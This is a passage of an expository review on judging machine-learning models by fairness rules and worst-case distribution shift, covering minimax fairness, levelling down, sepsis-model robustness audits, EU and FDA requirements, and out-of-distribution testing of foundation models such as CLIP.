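Three other positions lie outside this dispute. Strict egalitarians judge a distribution only by how equal it is. Prioritarians, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but that a large enough benefit to better-off people can still outweigh it. Sufficientarians want everyone to have enough and do not object to inequality above that level.

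Hertweck and colleagues illustrate the last position with ten people who each need five units of a medicine or food to survive, when only forty units are available. If the units were divided equally, each person would get four and all ten would die, whereas giving five units each to eight people would save those eight.

The table applies the five rules to A, B and a model C that is right 84% of the time in both groups. For priority, it averages everyone's squared error rate, so reducing a high error rate counts more than reducing a low one by the same amount.

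| Rule | Model A | Model B | Model C | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average accuracy | 94.2% | 91.65% | 84% | A |
| Maximin: highest worst-group accuracy | 60% | 85% | 84% | B |
| Strict equality: smallest gap between groups | 36 points | 7 points | 0 points | C |
| Priority: lowest average squared error rate | 95 | 72 | 256 | B |
| Sufficiency: at least 80% in each group | Fails | Passes | Passes | B or C |

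The result for priority depends on how much extra weight the rule gives the worse-off. Averaging the logarithm of accuracy gives them less, and A then ranks first. The result for sufficiency depends on the minimum chosen. All three models meet a minimum of 60%, and none meets 86%. For any minimum above 60% and up to 85%, B is the most accurate model that passes.

A developer can therefore defend B without accepting maximin, by arguing that 60% is too low for anyone or that errors in a badly served group deserve a few times the usual weight. These arguments are easier to justify than maximin because they don't require ignoring the other 95% of people.

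### Minimax fairness and equal error rates

Many fairness methods in machine learning use some version of equality. They require groups to have the same error rate, for example, or the same share of positive decisions. Minimax group fairness applies maximin instead, looking for the lowest possible error in the worst group. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, define it as

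h* = argmin max_a r_a(h), over all h in P

Here r_a(h) is the risk, or expected loss, of model h in group a. P is the set of Pareto-efficient models, which form the frontier described earlier, with each group's risk treated as a separate goal. Martinez and colleagues describe the requirement that h belong to P as avoiding unnecessary harm. It excludes C, which is less accurate than B in both groups.

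They also prove that a model with equal risks across groups is no better for any group than the minimax model. If a model has risk e in every group, its worst-group risk is e. The minimax model's worst-group risk cannot be higher than that, so its risk is at most e in every group.

With two groups, choosing the efficient model with the smallest gap gives the same result as minimax. With three, the two rules can differ. Suppose one model has error rates of 10%, 25% and 30%, and another has 15%, 20% and 32%. Neither is better for all three groups. The second has a smaller gap, 17 points instead of 20, but a higher error rate in its worst group.

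Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, find such models by reweighting the groups, much as group DRO does. Their algorithm trains a new model in each round and returns a random mixture of these models, so its guarantee applies to the mixture's expected error rate.

Diana and colleagues compared the minimax method with one for equalising error rates on COMPAS, where the task is to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. With groups defined by race and by sex, group error rates ranged from about 29.5% to 32.5% under minimax. The equalising method raised every group's error rate to between 38% and 39%, including those of the groups with the highest error under minimax. These rates were measured on the training data, and neither method is certain to find the best classifier, so the size of the increase may be particular to this experiment.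 In another experiment, on predicting bicycle rentals in Seoul, equalising errors across the seasons raised them in autumn and winter without lowering them in spring or summer.

Diana and colleagues also describe a less strict version:

minimise ε(h), subject to ε_k(h) ≤ γ for every group k

ε(h) is the overall error, ε_k(h) is the error in group k, and γ is the highest group error that somebody is willing to accept. If γ is as low as possible, this picks the minimax model with the best overall accuracy. A higher γ makes it a sufficiency rule with the average as a second criterion.

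The ceiling is essential if the concern is one type of error. A false positive on COMPAS is a defendant wrongly predicted to be arrested again, which could lead to unjustified imprisonment. Predicting that nobody will be arrested again reduces the worst group's false positive rate to zero, but the overall error is then 44%. With a ceiling of 5% on that rate, Diana and colleagues' method had an overall error of 39%. The model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 37% in its worst group.

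### Levelling down

Choosing C over B makes the groups equal by lowering accuracy in both. Philosophers call the objection to counting this as an improvement the levelling-down objection. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that methods for equalising groups often lower performance for both groups, or for one without helping the other.

Their main example is an imaginary system for predicting lung cancer that misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Developers can first move some Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk" where the system is least confident. This catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. At some point, further changes would reduce accuracy too much, but a gap may remain. A method that requires equality can close it by moving white patients from "high risk" to "low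 risk". The system then misses more cancers among white patients, and no Black patient benefits.

According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, this happens because developers ask for both equal rates and the highest possible accuracy. Changing the least confident predictions reduces accuracy the least, so the way to close a gap with the smallest loss of accuracy is to raise the rate in one group and lower it in the other. They found this pattern with two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, but acknowledge that the results do not show whether the losses were necessary for the gains. The pattern is hard to notice because standard reports often give only the gap and not each group's rate.

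Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group. On the training data of the Adult income dataset, an ordinary classifier gave women positive predictions at a lower rate than men. A standard parity method raised the women's rate and lowered the men's. Setting a minimum rate raised the women's rate to match the men's, which did not change. For a given level of equality, this approach usually reduces overall accuracy more than the standard method does.

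It also has a limit when resources are scarce. If a clinic can scan only 1,000 patients, calling more Black patients means calling fewer white patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues would not count this as levelling down, since the scans one group loses go to the other, but the clinic still has to decide how to divide them.

Most egalitarians value other things besides equality, so they can reply to the objection that C is better than B in one respect but worse overall. The objection then counts against using equality as the only criterion, but not against giving it some weight.

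Levelling down can also have useful indirect effects. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts settled whether the state's marriage law was valid. Supporters of same-sex marriage welcomed this as a temporary measure that increased the pressure for change. Similarly, a developer could withhold a model's full accuracy from the best-served customers until it had improved the model for the others. Levelling down can also help directly when people compete, as when colleges reduce the privileges of men's sports teams to fund women's teams.

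However, equal treatment can have the opposite effect. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them. Black residents gained no access to a pool, and the closure expressed the same contempt as segregation. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that levelling down needs a further purpose to justify it, and that users of fairness methods rarely state one. Their argument is convincing for cancer screening, where putting pressure on the developer would leave cancers undetected.

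### Ties and leximin

Maximin never ranks C above B, but it allows some levelling down, since it ranks B no higher than a model with 85% accuracy in both groups.

Diaz (2024), in *Pessimistic Evaluation*, shows how common such ties can be. He studies search engines and recommendation systems, which researchers usually rank by average performance over all queries or users. He associates the average with utilitarianism and the worst case with Rawls. When he scored the entries in a 2021 passage-search competition by their worst query, 83% of them tied. Most systems score zero on at least one query, either because each system fails on some query or because some queries are too hard for all of them.

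Diaz recommends leximin, a refinement of maximin from the economist Amartya Sen. It compares the lowest scores first, then the second-lowest if those are equal, and so on until two scores differ. Suppose one system scores 1, 0.9 and 0.1 on three queries, and another scores 1, 0.8 and 0.1. They tie under maximin, but the first wins under leximin. Leximin also ranks B above the model with 85% in both groups. It never ranks a system above one that is at least as good for everybody.

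Leximin can produce a very different ranking from the average. In Diaz's comparisons, one system fell from 6th place to 36th and another rose from 31st to 9th. This shows that the two rules measure different things, but not which one developers should use.

Leximin refines maximin but keeps its extreme priority for the worst-off. Scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 still beat scores of 1, 0 and 0, although the second set has the higher average. Leximin is also sensitive to chance, because even a tiny difference in the lowest score decides the comparison. For small groups, that difference may be mostly noise.

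### Are the people with the most errors the worst off?

Rawls intended the difference principle for the main institutions of a society and their effects on people's life prospects. Hertweck and colleagues note that he illustrates it with the average expectations of social classes. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls wrote that the principle was not meant for small-scale situations such as a doctor's treatment of patients. Choosing an X-ray classifier for a hospital is much closer to treating patients than to designing an economy.

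The classifier might be least accurate for patients of an expensive private clinic because the clinic uses an unusual scanner. The difference principle would give these patients no special claim. If courts or banks across a country all rely on one model, it could affect people's life prospects enough for the principle to apply. But applying it would require knowing how the model affects the least advantaged people overall, which error rates do not measure.

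Citing Rawls is therefore not enough to justify worst-group accuracy, which applies maximin to error rates. One possible separate reason is that everyone who depends on a public service is entitled to decent treatment from it, however well off they are otherwise. That supports a minimum standard more directly than it supports maximin.

Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of what people gain from a model. Suppose a cancer test is 85% accurate in each of two groups of 1,000 patients. The 150 errors are all missed cancers in the first group and all false alarms in the second. If a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the first group suffers ten times as much harm from errors, even though the test is equally accurate in both.

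The harm from each type of error also differs between uses. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that false alarms in breast screening can lead to unnecessary surgery. With suspected rabies, doctors continue treatment even after a negative test, because stopping it by mistake would be dangerous. A developer can account for this by replacing accuracy with a loss that weights each type of error separately. This doesn't affect the case for helping the worst-off group, but it may change which group is worst off.

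### Individuals inside the group

Theories of justice usually concern individuals, while a group's accuracy is an average over its members. Suppose the small group has 500 people, and model B is right 95% of the time for 400 of them and 45% of the time for the other 100, for an average of 85%. If model A is right 60% of the time for all 500, switching from A to B raises worst-group accuracy by 25 points but makes the 100 worst-served people worse off.

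Applying maximin to individuals makes all imperfect models tie when answers are either right or wrong, because each model gives somebody a wrong answer. Hertweck and colleagues suggest using the average outcome of the worst-off 5% of people instead.

They instead use group comparisons to detect whether departures from a just distribution fall systematically on some groups. Suppose six people earn €10, €20, €30, €40, €50 and €60 an hour. Members of a marginalised group earn €20, €40 and €60 in one distribution, and €10, €20 and €30 in another. The lowest wage is €10 in both, so maximin for individuals ranks them equally. Only the comparison between groups shows that the second distribution puts the marginalised group at the bottom.

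On this view, a low group score is evidence of a possible structural injustice but does not by itself measure how badly off the group's members are. Auditors therefore have reason to compare groups, even if they reject maximin, and to examine the worst-served individuals separately.

### One very hard group

Some groups have high error rates under every available model. Martinez and colleagues show why with cross-entropy, a common loss that is high when a model assigns a low probability to the correct label:

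r_a(h) = H(Y given X, a) + E[ D_KL( p(Y given X, a) ‖ h(X) ) ]

The first term is the uncertainty about the label that would remain even if one knew the true probabilities for group a, so no choice of model can reduce it. The second term measures how far the model's probabilities h(X) are from the true ones.

If the best achievable accuracy is much lower in one group than in the others, that group can determine the choice of model under maximin. Suppose the best achievable accuracy is 97% in an easy group and 63% in a hard one. One model scores 95% in the easy group and 61% in the hard group, and another scores 75% and 62%. Maximin favours the second model, although it is 20 points less accurate in the easy group and only one point more accurate in the hard group.

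Minimax regret avoids this by comparing each group's result with the best result that any available model could achieve for it:

regret_a(h) = r_a(h) − min r_a(h′), over all available models h′

The developer then chooses the model with the smallest worst-group regret. Measured in accuracy, the first model is 2 points below the best possible result in each group. The second is 22 points below in the easy group and 1 point below in the hard one, so the developer chooses the first. Agarwal and Zhang propose a training method of this kind in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022). The method would suit datasets such as the New York police stops, where the records of some groups may be noisier than those of others.

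However, regret can make bad service look acceptable. If a hospital uses an old scanner for one group of patients, even the best model may make many errors on their blurred images. That model has zero regret, but the patients still receive poor diagnoses. Regret helps judge the choice of model, but the hospital also needs the group's actual error rate to tell whether it needs a better scanner. The best achievable result is also hard to estimate for a small group, because there are few examples to train a model on.

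### When a gap does not show unfairness

A model can perform worse for one group than another even when no model could do better for either. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, study when this happens. They start with cases where the data represent the people the model will serve and where predicting accurately for every group fits the purpose of the decision.

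Suppose a diagnostic test gives either a clear or an ambiguous result, and the best model is right 95% of the time when the result is clear and 65% of the time when it is ambiguous. These rates are the same in two groups, but 90% of the first group and 50% of the second have clear results. The best model is then 92% accurate for the first group and 80% accurate for the second. It treats patients with the same test result alike, and a developer could remove the gap only by making the model worse for the first group.

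Pfohl and colleagues show that the right comparison depends on how the groups differ:

- If only the inputs differ in frequency, as in this example, the gap disappears between people with the same inputs. An evaluator can check this by reweighting one group to match the other.
- If only the disease differs in frequency and the model does not use group membership, the gap disappears between people with the same true label.
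- If the disease looks different in the two groups, a gap can remain after both comparisons. A model that ignores group membership may then be worse than necessary for one or both groups, and including this information could help.

These results are a stronger argument against equal accuracy than against maximin. Martinez and colleagues show that when the relation between input and label is the same in every group, one model is best for all groups, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Average accuracy and maximin then lead to the same choice, while equal accuracy requires a worse model for at least one group.

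A fixed minimum raises a different problem, because it may be impossible to meet. If a hospital requires 85% accuracy in every group, no model using this test can meet the standard for the second group. The hospital would have to find a better test or let doctors handle the ambiguous cases. A gap that no model can remove may also have an unjust cause, for instance if one group receives cheaper tests.

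All of these comparisons can fail if the records leave people out in a biased way, as the collection of biopsied skin lesions does. If doctors test one group only when symptoms are severe, the model may look equally accurate for both groups but still do badly for members of that group with milder symptoms. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to make explicit assumptions about how people entered the data.

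## How can a target be chosen and justified for a particular use?

A hospital cannot test a model under every future condition, but its staff often know which parts of their work might change. For example, they may expect doctors to order a certain blood test more often while the mix of patients stays much the same. Several methods turn this knowledge into a set of target distributions. Models that diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, illustrate how these methods work and differ.

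### Letting one part of the data change

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) examines how a sepsis model would perform if doctors changed how they order a laboratory test. Doctors tend to order tests for patients who seem ill, so the order is a clue to the diagnosis whatever the result. A model that relies on this clue may do worse at a hospital that tests nearly everyone.

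The method splits the variables into three sets. Z contains the variables whose distribution stays fixed, here the patients' demographics and whether they have sepsis. W contains what may change, here whether a doctor orders the test. V contains everything else, such as the test results. The data distribution is then a product of three factors:

P(Z) · P(W given Z) · P(V given W, Z)

Only the middle factor changes. Subbaswamy and colleagues look for the change that does the most harm, by searching the existing records for the worst subsample with a chosen share α of the patients:

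R_α = max over h of (1/α) · E[h(W, Z) · μ(W, Z)], with E[h(W, Z) given Z] = α

Here μ(W, Z) is the expected loss for patients with those values, and h is the fraction of them that enters the subsample. The condition on the right requires the same share α of every kind of patient to enter, so the ages and the rate of sepsis don't change. Li, Namkoong and Xia's audits also look for the worst subpopulation of a given size, but without this condition, so the subpopulation they find can have a different mix of patients. When Subbaswamy and colleagues let all the inputs vary, the ages in the worst subsample changed substantially.

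Their data came from 278,947 emergency visits to hospital A, where 2.1% of patients had sepsis and doctors ordered the test for 11%. They evaluated the model on 10,000 held-out patients. As the subsample shrank, test orders became more common in it and the model's accuracy fell. At α = 0.39, the ordering rate was 23%. Hospital B had similar patients and the same ordering rate, so the researchers could compare the estimate with a real result. The model was less accurate at B than at A, and its accuracy at B roughly matched the estimate for the subsample.

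This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison between two hospitals in the same network. The estimate describes the most harmful change of a given size, so performance at hospital B could have been much better without contradicting it. The researchers also needed B's ordering rate to know which subsample to look at.

Accuracy is also a poor measure here of how well a model detects sepsis, since a model that never reports sepsis would be 97.9% accurate in every subsample. With a different loss, the same method can estimate the share of sepsis cases the model detects.

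The search can also identify conditions in which a model is unsafe. In the smallest subsamples, test orders were only weakly related to sepsis. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that the model would do worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively, although even doubling the ordering rate did little harm. At every subsample size, the model was more accurate than qSOFA, a simple warning score that clinicians already use.

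The method can only reweight situations that occur in the data. Records from an emergency department cannot show how a model would do in intensive care, because some situations there never occur in an emergency department. Small subsamples also give noisy estimates, since halving α can roughly double the margin of error.

### When the worst case is absurd

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, show that the worst subsample can correspond to a hospital that could not exist. In their simulation, half the patients are sick. Doctors test 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones, and a model that uses both the test orders and the results is 75% accurate.

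Suppose an auditor searches for the worst 20% of sick patients and the worst 20% of healthy ones. Because 27% of the sick have no test and 27% of the healthy have one, the search can select only untested sick patients and tested healthy ones. The subsample then represents a hospital where doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. The same happens for any share below 27%, and the auditor can prevent it only by choosing a larger share.

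Thams and colleagues instead describe the change with a formula that has a few adjustable numbers:

P_δ(test given Y) = σ(η(Y) + δ₀ + δ₁Y)

Y is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one. η(Y) is the log-odds of a test in the original data, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a test, and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. The added term, δ₀ + δ₁Y, is the shift function. δ₀ raises or lowers testing for everyone, and δ₁ changes it further for sick patients only. If both are zero, the probability of a test stays the same as in the original data.

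The auditor then sets limits on δ₀ and δ₁. Thams and colleagues imagine a developer who shows clinical experts the worst case within the limits, asks whether it could happen, and narrows the limits if it could not. The table shows three rounds of their example. The testing rates in the last row are calculated from the formula.

| What may change | Worst case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Doctors test 27% of healthy and 73% of sick patients | 75% |
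| δ₀ and δ₁, without limits | Doctors test all healthy patients and no sick ones | 16% |
| δ₀ without limits, δ₁ between −1 and 1 | Doctors test nobody | 50% |
| δ₀ only, between −1.05 and 1.05 | Doctors test 11% of healthy and 49% of sick patients | 69% |

In the last round, the overall testing rate can fall from 50% to as low as 30%. A hospital with a smaller laboratory budget might plausibly make a cut that large.

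The model is the same in every row, yet its worst-case accuracy rises from 16% to 69% as the limits tighten. A developer who wants a good result could keep calling worst cases implausible until the score looks acceptable. Thams and colleagues' procedure makes this easier, because the experts see the accuracy together with the shift. It would be safer if the experts set limits from evidence about testing before seeing any accuracy figures, and if the developer published the rejected sets.

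Ordering rates at other hospitals could supply that evidence. If every patient at hospital A had the same chance of a test, the difference between its 11% ordering rate and hospital B's 23% would correspond to a δ₀ of about 0.88. An auditor with rates from fifty hospitals could choose a limit that covers nearly all of them.

### What the auditor has to supply

To use parametric robustness sets, as Thams and colleagues call them, an auditor needs:

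- a list of the variables that may change, and the recorded variables on which each of them depends
- a shift function for each change
- limits on the size of the changes
- a sample of records with the model's loss on each one

The auditor can estimate the loss after a change by reweighting the existing records, without the model itself or any data from a new hospital. If testing of sick patients falls from 73% to 49%, each tested sick patient gets a weight of about 0.67 and each untested sick patient a weight of about 1.9.

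With many adjustable numbers, it becomes hard to find the worst combination this way. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss near the original data by a quadratic function of δ:

E_δ[ℓ] ≈ E[ℓ] + δᵀg + ½ δᵀHδ

The slopes g and the curvatures H come from the original data. The test used computer-generated faces, a gender classifier, and 31 adjustable numbers for attributes such as baldness and glasses. With the length of the vector δ limited to 2, the shifts found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. With a limit of 10, the approximation estimated accuracy at 46.6%, but actual accuracy was 64.8%. Reweighting gave a much better estimate for the same shifts, 62.5%. An auditor can therefore use the approximation to find a harmful shift and reweighting to measure the harm.

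If the auditor forgets a change that later happens, the worst case will be too optimistic. One alternative is to cover every distribution within a certain distance of the data. *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) does this for differences in how a model treats groups. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far data points must move to turn one distribution into another. Its set of distributions keeps the share of each group and label fixed but lets the inputs move, even to values absent from the data, so it can include changes that nobody thought to name. However, clinicians can say whether a testing rate of 30% is realistic but would find it much harder to judge a Wasserstein distance.

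### The worst shift for the decision

So far, the worst shift has been the one that most increases the average loss per patient. But a hospital uses predictions to make decisions, and some prediction errors don't affect those decisions.

Suppose a rapid-response team can see ten patients per shift and chooses the ten with the highest predicted risk of sepsis. On one night, none of 100 patients has sepsis and the model wrongly flags 20. The model is 80% accurate, but the team misses no one with sepsis. On another night, 10 of 100 patients have sepsis and the model flags ten patients, six of whom have it. With four false alarms and four missed cases, the model is 92% accurate, but the team doesn't see the four patients it missed. A search for the lowest accuracy would pick the first night, although the second is more dangerous for patients.

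*Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (Ren, Byun and Wilder, 2024) searches for the shift that does the most damage to the decision. It compares the value of the decision made from the predictions with that of the best decision given the true outcomes. In the example, the loss is zero on the first night and four patients on the second.

The search is harder than with an ordinary loss because the effect of one patient depends on which other patients are present. Patients also do not arrive independently, since an outbreak of respiratory illness brings many similar cases on the same day. Ren and colleagues therefore allow changes, within set limits, in how often each kind of day occurs and which patients appear on a given day.

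The experiments used United States census data, with each state taking the place of a day. In one task, a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and a decision-maker could help only a fixed number of them. On average, the worst shift for accuracy caused only 14% as much decision loss as the worst shift for the decision. An auditor who tested only the worst shift for accuracy would have greatly underestimated the possible harm.

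That figure comes from one task and one way of training the models, so it is weak evidence of the size of the gap in a hospital. The worst shifts also differed between decisions, for instance when some people cost more to help than others or when the concern was unequal treatment of racial groups. A hospital that changes how it uses a model's predictions may therefore need a new worst-case analysis, even if the model and the patients stay the same.

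### From a score to a bounded claim

None of these searches settles what a developer may claim. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2026), Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt a procedure from psychological testing, where researchers have to justify the step from a test score to a conclusion about a person. They write the general form as

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A stands for additional assumptions, and I is the inference. The measurement supports the inference only if the assumptions hold. On this account, validity is a property of the conclusion that someone draws from a score, so the same test can support one claim and fail to support another. The procedure has four steps:

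1. Define the intended inference, including its scope.
2. State the conditions under which it would follow from the scores.
3. Gather evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the inference to what the evidence supports, then check the narrower version in the same way.

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply it to the claim that a model's error rate on ImageNet reflects its error rate in image classification generally. This claim requires that scores carry over to other image collections and that ImageNet's categories and labels represent the task well. The evidence on both is mixed. Recht and colleagues found that accuracy drops sharply on new collections. About 20% of ImageNet's images have several plausible labels, but the benchmark accepts only one. The ranking of models, however, stays much the same across collections, so Freiesleben and Zezulka give up the claim about error rates and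 keep one about rankings.

Following the same steps, the developer of the sepsis model would define the inference by replacing "robust across hospitals" with a claim that names the hospitals, the change and the measure. For example, the claim could be that accuracy in emergency departments stays close to its level at hospital A when doctors order the test more often. This follows from the analysis only if the patients are similar, test results relate to sepsis in the same way, and the records contain the information doctors use to decide when to order the test.

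Hospital B supports the claim for an ordering rate of 23%. But B belongs to the same network as A, and the analysis itself predicts worse results where doctors test indiscriminately. After the fourth step, the claim might read:

> The model's overall accuracy should be only slightly lower in an emergency department of this network than at hospital A if the department's patients are like hospital A's and its doctors order the test selectively and for at most about 23% of patients.

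Under Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness, the network, the patients and the testing habits determine the domain, but the developer still has to set the tolerance by replacing "slightly" with a number. The resulting claim is much weaker than "robust across hospitals", but a hospital can compare it with its own records.

A claim that hospitals should act on the model's predictions needs further support. Freiesleben and Zezulka require that the decision rule reflect the benefits and harms of each action, that it be fair across subgroups, and that using it have no undesirable effects on the wider system. Overall accuracy does not establish any of these. For example, it does not show whether nurses would start ignoring alarms if they were frequent.

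Narrowing a claim carries the same risk as tightening the limits on a shift, because a developer can restrict the claim to the hospitals where the model happened to do well. Testing the narrower claim on patients whose data were not used to choose it would give some protection.

### What regulators require

For systems that the European Union's AI Act classifies as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 10*, which incorporates the amendments of July 2026, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Where applicable, the data must have suitable statistical properties for the people or groups on whom the provider intends to use the system. They must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of the intended use, to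 the extent that its purpose requires. For a sepsis model, that setting would plausibly include a hospital's testing habits.

Providers also have to state their assumptions about what the data measure and represent, examine likely biases, and identify gaps in the data. For systems developed without training on data, these requirements apply only to the test data.

The target distribution depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets. Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance* defines that purpose as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions given in the instructions, technical documentation and sales materials. The provider therefore largely chooses the target distribution, but it cannot freely change that choice later. If it advertises a sepsis model to hospitals everywhere, for example, it will find it hard to defend test data from a single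 hospital network.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a high-risk system's life, and the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Neither article sets a minimum accuracy, lists the groups to compare or specifies whether to judge a system by its average or its worst-group performance. The high-risk duties will apply from the new dates of 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

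Providers with representative data still need to search for harmful shifts. A sample that represents a hospital today reflects its current rate of ordering laboratory tests. A model can pass an evaluation on that sample and still fail when a change in the laboratory's budget alters that rate. The robustness requirement gives providers a reason to examine such changes, but they still have to decide which ones.

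In the United States, manufacturers state the intended use of a medical device, including the patients it is for, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews whether the evidence supports that use. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, the FDA recommends test data that represent the intended population and separate results for relevant subgroups. The manufacturer proposes the target, and the agency can ask for more evidence or object to the claim.

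Subbaswamy and colleagues present their sepsis analysis from the position of a regulatory reviewer. The FDA funded their work, but they do not speak for the agency. A reviewer with their results could ask the manufacturer for a label warning that the model becomes less accurate in hospitals that test patients indiscriminately.

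## What is the target for a general-purpose model?

The developer of a sepsis model can say what it is for, who will use it and which records it learned from. None of this is as clear for a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. It may help one person with a tax form and the next with a computer program, and it has learned from much of the public web. Researchers call such systems foundation models because developers train them on broad data, then adapt them to particular uses.

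### When nobody can say what is new

So far, a distribution shift has meant a difference between one training distribution P and another distribution Q. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that this is too coarse for foundation models, which developers train in stages. Pretraining uses a huge collection of text or images, supervised fine-tuning uses examples of instructions with good responses, and post-training often uses people's preferences between answers. Each stage has its own distribution. A programming question in an unusual format may resemble plenty of pretraining text but none of the instruction examples. If the model gets it wrong, the cause may be a failure to follow the instruction rather than a lack of knowledge, in which case more programming text would be the wrong remedy.

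Many companies also keep their pretraining data secret, so outsiders cannot show that a test input is new to the model. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *OODBench*, where they call the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data "ill-defined" for vision-language models. As a proxy, they count an object as out-of-distribution if it is incidental to the scene or has an unusual form, because training mostly emphasises the main objects in a picture. To find such objects, they used networks that score how well an image matches a description, and people then checked the selection.

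The ten models Lin and colleagues tested did much worse on these objects. But many vision-language models contain a network much like the ones used to select the objects, so they may simply share those networks' weaknesses. Lin and colleagues report negligible overlap with the training data of open models, but only the companies that make the closed models can check this for theirs.

Researchers who control the training data can be more certain that a test input is new to the model. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a small language model trained only on TinyStories, a collection of stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typos. Adding one typo to a chosen share of the words therefore produces text that is almost certainly new to the model. The result is weak evidence about a model trained on the web, which has seen many typos.

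### Had CLIP already seen the sketches?

An older dispute concerned which images count as new to a model. In 2021 OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions. It did far better than ImageNet models on sketches, paintings and other renditions. Benchmark builders had chosen these images because they look unlike ImageNet's photographs, but such images are common on the web, where CLIP's training data came from.

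In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP succeeded because its training data contained near-copies of test images. For each image in a test set of sketches, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training data. They then removed every image from CLIP's web data that was more similar to a sketch than its closest ImageNet match, about 8.3 million out of 201 million, and trained CLIP again. Its accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. They would have expected about 14% based on the trend among ImageNet models. They concluded that close similarity was not the main explanation.

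This procedure might remove a sketch of a dog but keep sketches of other animals. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this and explained that they could not remove all sketches without first defining "sketch". They were unsure, for example, whether tattoos should count.

A group with several of the same members made that decision a year later. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, labelled 19,000 web images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They found that one of the 2023 training sets, from which the team had removed close matches to six tests, still contained around 11 million renditions or more. They then trained CLIP on three sets of 57 million images and tested it on cleaned versions of the usual benchmarks:

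| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them. This result is compatible with the 2023 conclusion, although the 2024 paper presents it as a direct challenge. CLIP did not need a close match for each test sketch, as long as it had seen many other renditions. The correction also applies only to renditions. On natural photographs with unusual viewpoints or difficult content, the model trained on natural images had about the same effective robustness as models trained on the full web mix.

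In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) made controlled additions of styles to the training data. On sketches, a CLIP model trained almost entirely on natural images scored 19.5%. Adding other styles, such as paintings and clip art, raised this to 30.1%, and a model that had also seen sketches of the tested objects scored 44.3%. Variety therefore helped with an unseen style, though much less than training on that style. Variety did not help with very rough drawings.

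When the training data included sketches of some of the possible answers but not of the tested objects, accuracy was 28.1%, slightly lower than with no sketches at all. The model may have learned that a sketch always shows one of the objects it has seen sketched. Using sketches of unrelated objects instead raised accuracy to 36.9%. Whether a sketch of a dog is "new" to a model therefore depends on which combinations of style and object it has seen, which can't be determined from a list of the styles in its training data.

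CLIP's exposure to sketches during pretraining matters mainly to people who expect it to do as well on a style that is rare on the web. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, then fail when the goal or the form of the interaction changes.

### What the claim is about

Wang, Liu and colleagues call a deployment open-ended if nobody can list or limit the possible shifts in advance. By definition, a method that protects against a fixed set of distributions, as DRO does, cannot cover such a deployment. A developer can still make a robustness claim about some of the ways people use the model.

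Their own proposal is to build systems that recognise an unfamiliar request and then look something up, use a tool or pass the request to a person. They argue that the model itself cannot practically be adjusted to handle some requests, such as questions about private documents it has never seen. With a search tool, a system may answer a question about yesterday's news even though nothing in its training data could help. A robustness claim about such a system therefore has to specify the tools as well as the requests, and a score achieved with web search does not carry over to a product without it.

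Developers still need a set of requests to test on. They can design a range of tasks, sample requests people already make, or look for the failures they fear most.

### A designed spread of tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, draws its tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Users can see what the target includes and argue about it, which is an advantage over a vague claim of general ability.

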